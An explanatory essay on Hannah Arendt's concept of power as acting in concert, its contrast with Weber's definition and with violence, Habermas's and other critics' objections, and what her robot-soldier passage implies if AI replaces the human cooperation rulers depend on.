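# Habermas's and realist critiques of Arendt's concept of power, and what they imply if AI replaces human cooperation

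## Arendt's concept of power and the argument that machines could end it

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-born American political theorist, used "power" to mean the ability of a group of people to act together. Most writers on politics use it to mean the ability of some people to make others do what they want. On Arendt's account, a government has power because enough people support it, and loses it when they stop. A government left with only its weapons has violence, which she distinguished from power and considered, in the pure case, its opposite. She developed the idea mainly in *The Human Condition* (1958), a philosophical study of labouring, making things and acting, and in *On Violence* (1970), a short book that grew out of the student revolts, the Vietnam War and the nuclear arms race.

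Many readers have found Arendt's concept of power too narrow, including the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the British social theorist Steven Lukes and various political realists, who start their accounts of politics from conflict and coercion. Because the concept equates power with people's cooperation, it also seems to imply, oddly, that a ruler whose machines did all his work, and who therefore needed nobody to cooperate, would have no power even if he could kill anyone he liked. Arendt discussed a version of this case, robot soldiers, in 1969 and treated it as the one development that could upset her view of how power and violence are related.

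### Weber's definition

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the usual view of power its best-known form. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), published posthumously, he defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. The definition covers any basis for that probability, including money, a gun, personal charm or a large following. Weber remarked that any conceivable quality of a person might, in the right circumstances, let him impose his will.

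Weber thought this too broad for sociology, so he added a stricter term, *Herrschaft* (translated as "imperative control"), for the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. To control many people this way, a ruler normally needs a staff who reliably carry out his orders. Weber doubted that pay, habit and personal loyalty were enough to hold such a staff together. Normally, its members must also believe that the ruler's position is legitimate. He also described regimes so secure that they drop every claim to legitimacy towards their subjects, because the subjects are helpless and the ruler's guards share his interests. Even then, what ties the guards to the ruler affects how the regime works.

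Weber knew that rulers need helpers, but he treated this as a fact learned from experience, with exceptions. The head of a household commands without any staff. A Bedouin chief who levies contributions from passing caravans needs a following, yet Weber could conceive of a single person exercising the same kind of control alone. Arendt makes the need for other people part of the meaning of the word "power". If machines replaced a ruler's staff, Weber's definition would still apply, but there might be nothing left that fits Arendt's.

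In *On Violence*, Arendt found that thinkers from Left to Right, among them Weber, Voltaire, the French political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel and the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, agreed that power means getting one's way with other people and that violence is its most flagrant form. She objected that a gun would then give the greatest power, as Mao Zedong said it does, and that nobody could explain how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. The Italian political philosopher Alexander Passerin d'Entrèves had tried to explain the difference by calling power "institutionalized" force, meaning force used according to law. Arendt thought this the most sophisticated attempt in the literature but rejected it because it makes power a milder kind of violence.

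Arendt preferred another tradition, which she considered just as old. The Athenians called their constitution an isonomy, or equality under law, and the Romans spoke of the *civitas*, the body of citizens. Eighteenth-century revolutionaries drew on these examples when they founded republics. They still talked of obedience to the laws, but in her reading they meant support for laws to which the citizens had consented. She acknowledged that this support is slower and less reliable than the obedience a robber gets with a knife.

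### Power over and power to

Political theorists mark this difference with the terms *power over* and *power to*. *Power over* is one party's capacity to get another to comply or to affect it against its interests. A landlord who can evict a tenant has power over the tenant. *Power to* is a person's or group's capacity to bring something about. A village that can dig a well has the power to do so, whether or not anyone in it gives orders.

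Weber defined power as "power over". Arendt's concept is a kind of "power to", and she thought the history of the word supported her. In *The Human Condition*, she pointed out that the Greek *dynamis* and the Latin *potentia* both suggest potential, and she traced the German *Macht* to *mögen* and *möglich* ("may" and "possible"), not to *machen* ("to make"). But her concept is much narrower than "power to" in general, because only a group can have power in her sense. A carpenter working alone can make a table, but Arendt would have called what the carpenter has strength.

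Arendt did not deny that people dominate one another. She objected that theorists who think the central question of politics is "Who rules Whom?" treat power, strength, force, authority and violence as five words for the means of ruling, and overlook what people do together when nobody rules.

### Arendt's terms

Arendt's definition of power rests on a special sense of the word "action". In *The Human Condition*, to act is to start something among other people, by word or deed. A person can make things alone but cannot act alone, because an action achieves something only when others take it up and carry it through. Arendt traced these two parts of action to the Greek verbs *archein*, to begin or lead, and *prattein*, to carry through and finish. Homer's Agamemnon is a king among kings, who depends on the others for help while they depend on him for the occasion to act. Later *archein* came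 to mean "to rule", so the person who began things now gave commands, and his subjects had a duty to carry them out. A ruler could then claim as his own what many people had achieved. Arendt thought the belief in a strong man who is powerful because he stands alone comes from accepting that claim.

Twelve years later Arendt put the definition in its best-known form. Power corresponds to the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together. People who say that a president is "in power" mean, on her account, that a certain number of people have empowered him to act in their name, and when that group disappears his power goes with it. She set four other terms beside power:

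- Strength is what a single person or thing has by nature and keeps in isolation, such as muscle or cleverness.
- Force, strictly speaking, is the energy that physical or social movements release, as in "the forces of nature" or "the force of circumstances".
- Authority is the standing of a person or office whom others obey without question, and without either coercion or persuasion.
- Violence is the use of implements to coerce; the implements multiply a person's natural strength and can in the end replace it.

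Arendt's example of authority is a father, who can lose it either by beating his child or by starting to argue with him. She had already written in the essay *What Is Authority?*, collected in *Between Past and Future*, that authority excludes external coercion and has already failed where someone uses force. In *The Human Condition*, she used "force" for what one man with the means of violence can exert against his fellows, which she later called violence.

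Arendt recognized that the five things often occur together in practice. She wrote that nothing is more common than a mixture of power and violence, and that the established power of institutions often looks like authority. On her account, society could not function unless people usually followed institutions' requests without asking why. Her example of what happens when they don't was a New York subway train whose doors had failed. Transit officials asked the passengers to leave, but they refused, and the line stood still for four hours.

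Power in Arendt's sense can also be oppressive. She allowed that a majority without a constitution to restrain it can crush a minority and smother dissent without violence. Jeffrey Jurgens, in *When Power Runs Riot* (2015), adds a harsher case from the United States before the Civil War, where groups of white men attacked black people and abolitionists while white onlookers applauded and local patrols often only limited the damage. Jurgens suspects that Arendt did not fully appreciate how often popular support and violence have combined in this way. Her own earlier idea of power was much darker. Hauke Brunkhorst, in *The Productivity of Power* (2006), traces it to *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), where power is a mechanism that expands for the sake of expanding and ends by destroying itself. On Brunkhorst's account, Arendt did not come to see the same restless capacity as something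 that also founds and establishes until *The Human Condition*. In both versions, no single subject has power at its disposal.

### Why power needs numbers and violence needs implements

If power is people acting together, it needs people by definition. Arendt cited James Madison's remark that all governments rest on opinion, and argued that a government's power depends on how many people share the opinion that supports it. Violence depends less on numbers because tools can make up for them. One person with bare hands cannot coerce a crowd, but one machine-gunner can hold off hundreds of well-organised people. Arendt called "All against One" the extreme form of power and "One against All" the extreme form of violence, which is never possible without instruments.

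*The Human Condition* seems to contradict this, because it calls power astonishingly independent of material factors, including numbers. It notes that a comparatively small, well-organised group can rule a large and populous empire almost indefinitely, and that poor countries have prevailed over rich ones. The two books are consistent if power always requires several people acting together but does not require them to outnumber the other side. Whether the larger group has more power then depends on whether its members act. *On Violence* describes a handful of students who break up a large lecture while the majority, who had voted for normal teaching, watch. The majority could stop them but declines to use its power, and by looking on it becomes, in Arendt's words, the "latent ally" of the minority, which an opinion poll would not have shown.

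Arendt held that power cannot be stored, because it exists only while people actualise it. It springs up between them when they act together and vanishes when they disperse, and no amount of wealth makes up for its loss. A government can keep rifles in a depot for twenty years until it needs them, but it has no way to stockpile people's readiness to act together. Organisation keeps people together after the moment of action has passed, and by staying together they keep their power alive. On this view, laws, parliaments and ministries are only the form that past support has taken, and they petrify once people stop supporting them.

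Arendt argues in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the essay that grew into the later book, that power also differs from violence in how people defend it. Violence is a means, so whoever uses it has to justify it by an end, and the justification grows weaker the further off the end is. Power needs no such justification, because a group must already have it before its members can pursue any ends together. It does need legitimacy, which comes from the way the group first came together.

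### Why even a tyrant needs supporters

Arendt argued that even a tyrant depends on other people, although tyranny seems the clearest counterexample to her concept of power because one man holds great power against the will of everyone else. He needs helpers to carry out violence, though he may not need many. Following Montesquieu, she called tyranny the most violent and least powerful form of government.

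Arendt observes that a government nearly always has far better weapons than its people. She thinks the gap has always been so wide that technical improvements make hardly any difference. If weapons decided the outcome, no revolution could ever have succeeded. But somebody has to fire the weapons, so the government's superiority lasts only as long as soldiers and police obey and are willing to use them. A ruler cannot secure their obedience by issuing another command, because someone would have to obey that command too. Their obedience depends instead on what they think of the government, and on how many of them share that opinion. Once they stop obeying, the weapons are useless to the government and may change hands.

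Most of her examples concern that moment. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within hours. In May 1968, when student protests had shaken the French state, President de Gaulle left Paris to ask General Massu for the army's backing, which he could not secure by command alone. Arendt observed that he made concessions in return, including an amnesty for his former enemy General Salan.

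Slavery was the most despotic domination Arendt knew of. The slaves always outnumbered the master, and she argued that the masters' organised solidarity held them down more than any superior means of coercion. In a note she cited the Greek writer Xenophon, who said the merit of the city-state was that its citizens acted as bodyguards to one another against slaves. The example shows how little consent her concept requires from those at the bottom. The masters had power in her full sense because they acted in concert, and they used it on people outside their group. A totalitarian ruler also needs such a group, and has one in the secret police and its network of informers.

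Arendt did not think that power always defeats violence. She saw the Czechoslovaks' non-violent resistance to Soviet tanks in 1968 as a textbook clash between the two, and she thought violence was almost certain to win such a clash. She also thought that Gandhi's movement would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin or Hitler. But she recognized cases where power succeeded. The philosopher Richard Bernstein, in his entry on *Violence*, recalls how much she admired the Danes, who refused to help the German occupiers round up the country's Jews, and instead warned the Jews and took them to Sweden in fishing boats. When Arendt wrote of the ascendancy of power over violence, she meant that those who use violence on any scale depend on power to do so.

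Violence also harms the victor. A foreign occupier needs local people to govern on his behalf, because without them he has no power in the country. If unarmed people resist and he can stop them only by mass slaughter, he loses what he fought for, since, as Arendt put it, "nobody can rule over dead men". The extreme case is terror, her name for the form of government in which violence has destroyed all power and stays in control. Such a regime attacks its supporters as well as its enemies because it fears power in anyone's hands. Once it begins killing its former executioners, power has disappeared entirely. She believed that the Soviet leadership abandoned Stalin's methods because its officials saw the country heading for paralysis.

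### The robot-soldier passage

Arendt mentions robot soldiers twice in "Reflections on Violence", which *The New York Review of Books* published in February 1969. Near the beginning, she lists uncomfortable new developments in weaponry. A few nuclear weapons could wipe out every other source of national power, and biological weapons might let small groups upset the strategic balance. She also cites a forecast by the engineer M. W. Thring, from a 1968 collection on future weapons, that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. She wrote that these developments amounted to a reversal in the relationship between power and violence.

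The argument appears in the second mention, in the third part of the essay, between her analysis of revolutions and the example of the slave-owners. Arendt writes that no government has ever rested exclusively on the means of violence, and that even the totalitarian ruler needs his police and informers. Only the development of robot soldiers, she says, could change the ascendancy of power over violence. They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man at a push button destroy whomever he pleases. She kept the passage in the book almost word for word, and added that torture is the totalitarian ruler's chief instrument.

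Arendt singled out robots even though she had said that better weapons make hardly any difference. A better rifle still needs a soldier, who may refuse to fire it or may hand it to the crowd. A robot soldier removes the person who could refuse, so Thring's machines mattered to her argument in a way that a larger bomb did not. *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* (Champlin, 2011) adds that the robots would have to be perfectly obedient. With such robots, those who govern could stop depending on citizens' support.

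Arendt's claim is hedged and fairly narrow. She says that robot soldiers "could" change the relationship, and that they would "conceivably" let one man with a push button destroy people. She does not say that he could also collect taxes, run a railway or find out what his subjects are planning. In April 2013 Roger Berkowitz applied the passage to military drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*. He wrote that drones threaten the age-old dependence of even the loneliest tyrant on people who will do his bidding. He conceded that no tyrant becomes fully independent, because somebody must build, program and maintain the machines. But he thought that programmers and electricians would find it much easier to justify their part in such a state than soldiers and secret agents do, which would leave the ruler with helpers who are less likely to refuse.

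### The substitution argument

Arendt considered machines that replace soldiers. One can extend the thought to every kind of work for which a ruler or an organisation has needed people: policing, informing, keeping records, judging cases, growing food, writing propaganda, building and repairing the machines themselves. Call it *substitution* when AI does work for which a ruler or organisation previously needed people to cooperate. The *substitution argument* then holds that substitution dissolves power, because power consists in people's cooperation. Arendt never stated it. Set out in steps, it runs:

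1. Power is the ability of a group of people to act in concert, and it lasts only as long as the group holds together.
2. A ruler therefore has power only through the people who cooperate with him.
3. AI can come to do all the work for which the ruler needed those people.
4. The machines that do this work are implements. They do not take the people's place as members of a group that acts in concert.
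5. When a ruler no longer needs people's cooperation, the cooperation ends.

Conclusion: when substitution is complete, no group acts in concert behind the ruler. His power has dissolved, and he rules by violence alone.

The definition of power and the ruler's dependence on a group come directly from Arendt, and the claim that the machines are implements comes almost directly from her. In *The Human Condition* she ties action and power to the fact that many different people live together, and in *On Violence* she says that the tools of violence can replace strength but never says that they can replace power. The claim about what AI can do is a prediction, and her concept has no bearing on whether it will come true. The argument also assumes that rulers will let support lapse, or drive it away, once they can manage without it. This step is the easiest to overlook, but the argument needs it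 because a popular ruler might acquire a perfectly obedient army and still have millions of willing supporters. That ruler would have power in Arendt's sense without needing it.

The argument also concerns the end of the process, when machines have replaced all of a ruler's helpers. Arendt made a government's power proportional to the number of people who support it, so a ruler who replaced half of his helpers with machines, and lost their support, would have less power but still some.

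Weber defines power as the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance. A ruler whose machines never refuse an order is more likely to do this than any earlier ruler, so by this definition he has more power over his subjects than any of them had, even though power in Arendt's sense has shrunk.

### Three readings of "dissolves"

The word "dissolves" in the conclusion can mean at least three things, and people who find the argument obvious may have different ones in mind.

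The claim that machines could end power could mean that the subjects lose their power (the *subjects' loss*). They used to be able to strike, desert or stop paying taxes, and the ruler had to take account of that. Once machines replace their cooperation, he no longer has to.

One could also mean that nobody has power any longer, neither the subjects nor the ruler, and that only violence remains between them, whether used or held in reserve. This is the *violence alone* reading.

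Or one could mean *transfer*, in which the power that soldiers, clerks and workers used to share passes to whoever controls the machines. Most people would probably interpret the case this way if they heard it described without mention of Arendt.

In Arendt's sense of the word, power cannot transfer to whoever controls the machines. She holds that power is never the property of an individual, so one man at a push button cannot own it. He cannot produce it with his machines either. Arendt writes that the barrel of a gun yields the most effective command and the most perfect obedience, but that power can never grow out of it. *The Human Condition* also states that violence can destroy power but can never substitute for it. The controller gains power over other people, which is power in Weber's sense. Someone who says that power passes to him is therefore using a different definition from Arendt's,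 which is legitimate if they recognize the change.

Locating the loss of power in the subjects is closer to Arendt's text but covers only half of it. She thought that subjects under tyranny lose the capacity to speak and act together. The Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* describes two ways this happens, the slow decline of public life into technocracy and the violent suppression of places where people have begun to gather. But Arendt also wrote that tyranny condemns the rulers as well as the ruled to impotence and futility. And subjects who lose their leverage over a ruler do not necessarily lose power in her sense. Workers whose strike no longer hurts anybody can still meet, argue, decide and march, and while they do so they have power, though it may win them nothing from the ruler.

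In Arendt's terms, violence without power best describes a state run by machines. She held that power and violence are opposites, and that where one rules absolutely, the other is absent. She already recognized that a population could be tightly controlled while nobody had power. One of her cases was terror at its height. Another was "rule by Nobody", a fully developed bureaucracy in which no official answers for what is done and everyone is equally deprived of the power to act. She called this a tyranny without a tyrant. The comparison is inexact, because her bureaucracies consisted of people and a state run by machines would presumably have at least one person in charge.

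In the robot-soldier passage, Arendt claims only that violence might stop depending on power, not that power would disappear. That conclusion also requires her claim, in the next part of the essay, that violence left to its own course ends by destroying power. So on her account, robots would first free the ruler from the need for support. His subjects would lose their power later, when he used the robots to break up whatever they did together, or when fear and suspicion kept them apart. A ruler who had the machines but left people alone to meet and organise would not yet have destroyed their power.

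The other qualification is that Arendt imagined one man controlling the machines. If a junta, a family or a company's board controls them, and its members have to agree before using them, then the members are acting in concert and have power, as the slave-owners did. This is true however small the group is and however helpless everyone outside it is. Their rule rests on violence alone only if one member can use the machines without the others.

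## Habermas's first objection: Arendt leaves out strategic action

The members of a junta who act in concert probably also scheme against one another, trade favours and try to get their own people into the best posts. Arendt's definition of power covers none of that, which Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought was a serious gap. He accepted that power first arises when people reach agreement by talking to one another. But people then compete for power, hold on to it and use it, often in ways that have little to do with reaching agreement.

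Habermas made the objection in a 1976 essay. Arendt had died the year before, so she never answered it. The journal *Social Research* published an English translation in 1977 as *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power*, and several collections have reprinted it, including one edited by Steven Lukes.

Habermas learned a great deal from Arendt but was slow to say so. *A Case of Communicative Learning?* (Verovsek 2019) traces her influence on him. His first book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), is a history of how private citizens came to discuss politics in public. It names Arendt only three times, yet in 2011 he said that *The Human Condition* had given him "essential stimuli" for it. In a 1966 letter he called her frightfully reactionary but even more impressive. That year he also reviewed her book *On Revolution* and praised her for recognizing that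 political freedom requires discussion without domination. By 1980 he was telling students at the New School, where she had taught, that he had learned from her how to approach a theory of communicative action.

### Weber, Parsons and Arendt

Habermas uses *communicative action* to mean action that people coordinate by reaching an understanding through reasons. In *strategic action*, a person treats other people's decisions as means or obstacles to his own success. Two neighbours act communicatively if they discuss whether to rebuild the wall between their gardens and go ahead because both find the reasons good. If one of them gets his way by mentioning that he could report the other's unlicensed shed, he acts strategically.

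Habermas used this contrast to compare three concepts of power. He placed Weber's in what he called a teleological model of action, in which a person has a goal and chooses the means to reach it. Reaching it often requires other people to behave in a certain way, so the person needs a means of getting them to do so, such as threats, persuasion or a skilful arrangement of their choices. On Habermas's reading, Weber uses "power" to mean control of such means.

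The American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1902–1979) seems at first to be closer to Arendt. He defined power as the capacity of a whole social system to get things done for collective goals. He compared it with money, because a society can create more of it and one person's gain need not be another's loss. Habermas thought that Parsons had nevertheless kept Weber's model and put a social system where Weber had an individual. The system has goals, and the citizens' support is one of the resources for reaching them. What drops out is the difference between support that people give because they have talked a matter over and support that somebody has extracted from them. (Lukes, by contrast, grouped Parsons with Arendt.)

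Arendt starts from communicative action. Habermas, quoted in Barreyro's *The purest form of communicative power*, describes power in her account as "the ability to agree upon a common course of action in unconstrained communication". No member of the group is a means to another member's goal, because the members form the goal together as they talk. Habermas thought this explained where power comes from, which Weber and Parsons take for granted. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), he valued her emphasis on the origin of power instead of the means of employing it.

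He also thought her concept helped to explain what goes wrong in mass societies. In her account, totalitarian rulers mobilise people isolated by terror and mistrust, and destroy the exchange of opinions through which those people could form power of their own. Habermas saw a milder version of this danger in representative government, where parties can become channels for people who take part in politics without discussing it. Barreyro recounts that he also noticed Arendt returning to one kind of scene, in which revolutionaries pick up power lying in the streets, unarmed people face foreign tanks, or a convinced minority breaks a law whose legitimacy it disputes.

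Habermas's comparison is wrong on one point, his claim that Arendt calls "violence" what Weber calls power. Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, points out that she kept "violence" for the use of implements and never applied it to manipulation in general, let alone to persuasion, which she considered the typical way for citizens to deal with one another. But with violence defined this narrowly, Arendt has no term for some kinds of coercion. A party boss who threatens to withhold a nomination uses no implements, so he commits no violence. He isn't acting in concert with the person he threatens, so he isn't exercising power in her sense either. Her other three terms, strength, force and authority, don't fit him any better.

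### Generating, acquiring and using power

Habermas distinguished between generating political power, acquiring and maintaining it, and using it. For example, residents of a town where the government plans a motorway meet, argue and agree to oppose it, and their agreement generates power. Some of them then found a party and acquire power, mostly through strategic action. They pick the districts they can win, attack their rivals' record, and after the election give up a demand about schools to get the transport ministry. The new minister uses power when she cancels the contracts, and civil servants who never attended a meeting carry out her orders because the law entitles her to give them.

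On Habermas's view, Arendt's concept describes the residents' meetings and nothing after them. He thought she was right about the meetings, and sided with her against theorists from Thomas Hobbes to Joseph Schumpeter who looked at the struggle for office and concluded that power is the ability to win it. Politicians who win office borrow power that other people have created. The minister can cancel the contracts only because people recognise her right to do so, and no amount of skill in the coalition talks could have produced that recognition.

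But Habermas counted the struggle for office as part of politics. He attributed Arendt's narrower view to her attachment to the Greeks. Their main example of strategic action was war, which a city fought outside its own walls. Arendt likewise regarded strategy as unpolitical and a matter for experts. Modern states also have strategic contests within them, and the law provides for these. The constitution permits an opposition, parties and associations compete, and unions may strike. In the words Barreyro quotes, "the struggle for political power is normalized through the institutionalization of strategic action". A concept of politics that omits strategic action therefore leaves out most of politicians' everyday work.

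Habermas's distinction also matters for understanding how long power lasts. If laws and offices let officials keep using power that nobody is renewing, their orders may work for years after the agreement behind them has gone, and perhaps longer if machines carry them out. Arendt allows for some delay when she says that unsupported institutions petrify, but she had no name for what the officials have during that delay.

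Arendt did explain how the group itself stays together, which is through promises. The Hannah Arendt Center compares this to the way keeping promises steadies a person's identity over time. Mutual promises similarly give common action some consistency, while leaving it more flexible than a stockpile would. The members still have to keep renewing their promises. So promises explain how residents could remain a movement between meetings, but they hardly explain how a minister can command strangers.

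### Administration and the economy

Habermas traced Arendt's neglect of strategic action to a wider fault, which was that she applied an ancient Greek division to modern societies. The Greeks kept the city, where free men dealt with common affairs, apart from the household, where women and slaves did the work of keeping everyone alive. Arendt therefore treated the entry of economic questions into public life as a harmful confusion. In Habermas's view, this meant she could understand how state and economy had grown together under capitalism only as a disease. If one takes her literally, she wants a state with no social problems to administer and a politics without social policy, so public freedom would have nothing to do with how a society organises its welfare. He said that no modern society could conceivably follow that path.

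The objection matters for a theory of power because administrations and markets coordinate people who have not agreed on anything. When a company's orders fall and it closes a plant, its suppliers cut their output without anyone convincing them that the closure was right. When an agency changes a rule, thousands of people can lose a benefit. Someone who looks for power only where citizens talk to one another will miss both, although either may affect more people than months of public debate.

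Kenney replies that Habermas has mistaken Arendt's analytical distinctions for a classification of institutions. Arendt herself said that the things she distinguished often occur together, and when she wrote about actual wars she looked for power in them as well as violence. She also described an organisation of scientists who had renounced politics as a political institution. On this reading, a budget debate has both a political and an economic side, and Arendt's complaint is that the economic side has come to dominate.

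This answers the crudest version of the charge, that Arendt wants to send modern people back to Athens, but not the whole charge. Kenney himself concedes that many passages support Habermas's reading, and one of Arendt's best-known historical claims depends on something close to it. In *On Revolution* (1963), she argued that the French Revolution went wrong largely because its leaders took up the misery of the poor, a problem that hardly troubled the American founders. That is difficult to argue if politics and economics are only two aspects of the same events.

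### Acting together or deliberating together

The American philosopher David Luban thought that Habermas had changed Arendt's concept before criticising it. In *On Habermas on Arendt on Power* (1979), he wrote that Habermas had turned action in concert into "deliberation in concert", and that the result contained more Habermas than Arendt. The British political theorist Margaret Canovan took this further in *A Case of Distorted Communication* (1983), whose title borrows Habermas's term for communication warped by domination or ideology. She attributed the distortion in this case to "intellectual vitality on the part of the reader" (quoted in Verovsek). She thought Habermas had missed what mattered most to Arendt, the plurality of people who live together but remain different from one another. On her reading of Arendt, discussion will not bring these people to agreement, but public institutions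 hold them together in freedom while they continue to disagree.

In Habermas's essay, the members of a group must form a common will through communication aimed at agreement before the group has power. But in Arendt's work, as Kenney explains, they need only make each other specific and limited promises, and their opinions and wills stay as diverse as before. She took the compacts of the settlers who came to North America as a model. One settler might have joined out of piety and another because he feared the winter. Both could still keep the promise, and the colony would have had power in her sense.

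This weakens Habermas's objection considerably. He draws a sharp line between communicative and strategic action, and everything short of agreement on reasons tends to fall on the strategic side. Because he places Arendt's concept of power wholly on the communicative side, ordinary politics looks foreign to it. Arendt drew no such line. She counted rhetoric as part of politics and described political judgement as wooing other people's agreement. A speaker who stirs a hesitant crowd into marching has helped it to act in concert, even if nobody in the crowd could reconstruct the argument afterwards. Volk, in *Hannah Arendt und die Kritik der Macht*, similarly objects to the common reading that power in Arendt's sense is good by definition and never repressive, and her own example of the slave-owners supports him.

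Luban's and Canovan's arguments help Arendt less in the case of the party boss. He hasn't wooed anybody, and the person who gives in to him has made no promise as an equal. If her concept of power covers action and not only deliberation, it includes much campaigning and coalition-building, but it still excludes threats and deceit.

### Competition in Arendt's politics

Kenney observes that Habermas, in presenting Arendt as a theorist of agreement, also leaves out how competitive politics is in her account. Conflict was part of that account from the start, because she took from the Greeks the idea of an *agonal* politics. This is a contest in which courage is the chief political virtue and people try to distinguish themselves by what they say and do in front of others.

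Competing for distinction differs from competing for office, though. An orator who outshines the others doesn't reduce their ability to act, and he needs them as rivals and as an audience. But when a party wins a majority, it gets the ministries and the other parties don't. That gives people a reason to mislead or blackmail one another that the desire for distinction alone doesn't, and Habermas accused Arendt of leaving out this kind of competition.

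Kenney gives a more useful account of it when he discusses how regimes dominate. He argues that a ruling group needs only more organised support than any rival. It can therefore keep its position by restricting where opponents can meet, or by using limited violence to break up their groups. His example is Chile, where General Augusto Pinochet overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. Allende had been elected with less than 40 per cent of the vote, and his government was divided. Kenney suspects that Pinochet had more support on the day of the coup than many people were later willing to admit. Fifteen years later, in the plebiscite that ended his rule, Pinochet still received about 45 per cent of the vote.

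In this account, people compete for power in Arendt's sense, and the winners are those who can still act together. But they win by treating other people's capacity to act together as an obstacle, which is strategic action as Habermas defined it. Kenney has shown that Arendt's concept is compatible with an account of strategy, though he had to supply that account himself.

Kenney also defends Arendt for keeping strategy out of politics in the strict sense. In his view, a person who acts strategically treats others as objects that happen to have wills, and so tends to deny the plurality on which politics depends. Such conduct is common in politics in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't make an activity political. Kenney adds that Habermas later came to the same conclusion. In 1976 Habermas had classed strategic action with communicative action because both are social, whereas a person can use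 a tool alone. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he placed it under goal-directed action instead. This concedes less than Kenney suggests, because the later book still treats strategic action as a kind of social action, and Barreyro notes that Habermas never gave up the concept as a tool for understanding politics in complex societies.

Habermas's objection therefore holds only in a narrower form. Arendt's theory has a place for conflict, but it lacks a term for getting one's way through bargains, threats or deceit where nobody uses implements. She also explained how officials come to be empowered much better than what they can then do. Brunkhorst thinks that she partly fixed this herself between *The Human Condition* and *On Revolution*, by adding a structural concept of power to one that had rested on action alone, though she never explained the change. The later book is largely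 about constitutions, under which one office's power checks another's. These criticisms don't undermine her view of where power comes from, which Habermas shared.

### The repair in *Between Facts and Norms*

Habermas returned to the problem in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy. In the meantime he had distinguished two ways that modern societies coordinate people's actions. In the *lifeworld*, people share a language and a stock of beliefs and coordinate by talking. In *systems* such as the economy and the state administration, money and official power coordinate their actions without anyone having to agree. He worried that the systems were encroaching on the lifeworld, and Flynn recalls in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy* that he had hoped only for a "democratic dam" to hold them back. By 1992 he thought that citizens could go further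 and direct the administration by making law.

To explain how, he divided political power in two and set a further kind beside it:

- *Communicative power* is what citizens generate when they form shared convictions in free public discussion.
- *Administrative power* is the state's capacity to issue and enforce binding decisions.
- *Social power* is a measure of an actor's chances of asserting his own will and interests in social relationships, even against the opposition of others.

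Habermas's definition of social power is almost the same as Weber's definition of power. By then Habermas was using both Weber's and Arendt's concepts and no longer asking which of them had defined "power" correctly.

Law connects citizens' discussions with the administration. Suppose tenants in several cities complain about sudden evictions. Their associations compare cases, newspapers report on them, and parties debate the issue. Parliament passes a statute that requires a court order for every eviction and gives a housing office a staff, a budget and the right to impose fines. The officials need not share the tenants' convictions, or even know about them, because their job is to apply the statute. Habermas calls law a transformer because it turns what people say in ordinary language into a form that a bureaucracy or a business can process.

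On this account, state power is legitimate only if officials remain tied to laws that citizens' communicative power has produced, and if privileged interests don't take over the process. If a landlords' association or the ministry dictates a statute to parliament, the housing office will enforce it just as efficiently, but the decision has bypassed the citizens. Habermas objects to businesses and pressure groups that convert social power directly into political decisions or use it to manipulate opinion. He doesn't condemn social power as such, since people need some material security before they can take part in public life at all.

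Habermas also gives strategy a regular place in lawmaking. Flynn explains that Habermas expects legislators to argue about what would work, what their community values and what is just, but also to bargain where interests conflict. This bargaining is strategic, and Habermas requires only that it follow fair procedures. This account largely answers his own objection of 1976. It covers the motorway party's coalition talks and the minister's orders, and connects both to the residents' meetings.

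The scheme is less clear about where communicative power arises. Flynn finds two answers in the book. In some passages, citizens generate it wherever they reach shared political convictions, whether in a union hall or in parliament. In others, citizens outside parliament gain only influence, which becomes communicative power after passing through elections and parliamentary debate. Habermas told Flynn that he had intended the second, narrower version and had mainly been thinking of voting, though he granted that the wider one had merit.

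The narrow version keeps little of Arendt's concept, because a crowd that confronts tanks would have at most influence, not power. Flynn favours the wide version, partly because citizens need some power of their own to oppose social power in public debate. Barreyro goes further and argues that citizens can generate communicative power independently of the political system and even against it. She points to the 1976 essay, whose examples come from the streets, and to a remark in the preface of *Between Facts and Norms* that communicative freedom has an "anarchistic core" that democratic institutions must draw on. One advantage of the narrow version is accountability, since people in a crowd may have convinced one another without hearing from anyone who would have objected. Flynn accepts that power which arises in discussion is not democratic until it has passed a test in which everyone has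 a chance to take part.

It is also unclear how much communicative power can do. Habermas attributes it to the motivating force of good reasons, which he admits is weak. Someone who accepts a claim for reasons takes on a kind of obligation, and many such obligations add up to a potential that officials, he writes, "should not ignore". But officials may still be able to ignore it, whereas a government cannot ignore soldiers who stop obeying, as in Arendt's example. Luban's remark about deliberation applies more strongly here than it did to the essay, because by 1992 Habermas had left citizens to supply reasons and votes and had moved the capacity to carry out decisions almost entirely into the administration.

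### Allen's criticism

In *The Unforced Force of the Better Argument* (2012), Amy Allen, an American philosopher who writes on power and critical theory, criticises Habermas for trying to separate communicative power from other kinds of power by keeping it free of strategy. Habermas does set a demanding condition. According to a passage that Flynn quotes, communicative power "can develop only in undeformed public spheres", where nothing has distorted communication. Strategy may then enter politics at the bargaining table or in the ministries, but not in the public spheres where communicative power develops.

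A defender of Habermas could answer that this is an ideal which actual debates approach to different degrees, and he does speak of discussion as more or less rational. But the strategic part of a real debate can seldom be separated from the rest. The organiser of a campaign against evictions may believe every word she says and still time her speech for the evening news, put the most sympathetic tenant on the platform and keep quiet about a case that would embarrass her side. If any of this spoils the result, hardly any movement has ever generated communicative power; otherwise, Habermas needs to say how much strategy is too much. Thomas Biebricher proposes to supplement Habermas's theory with a strategic analysis of the state in the manner of Michel Foucault, the French historian and philosopher. That would improve the picture of the state but leave the problem of strategy among citizens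 unsolved.

*Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit* (2009) returns to Arendt for a remedy, and her concept does have the advantage on this point. On her account, the people who march against the evictions have power because they are acting in concert, whatever the organiser intended. Habermas also wants communicative power to make laws legitimate, so he can't settle the matter as easily. He has to distinguish convictions that people have reached freely from those that somebody has planted in them, and he thought Arendt had given up the means of doing so.

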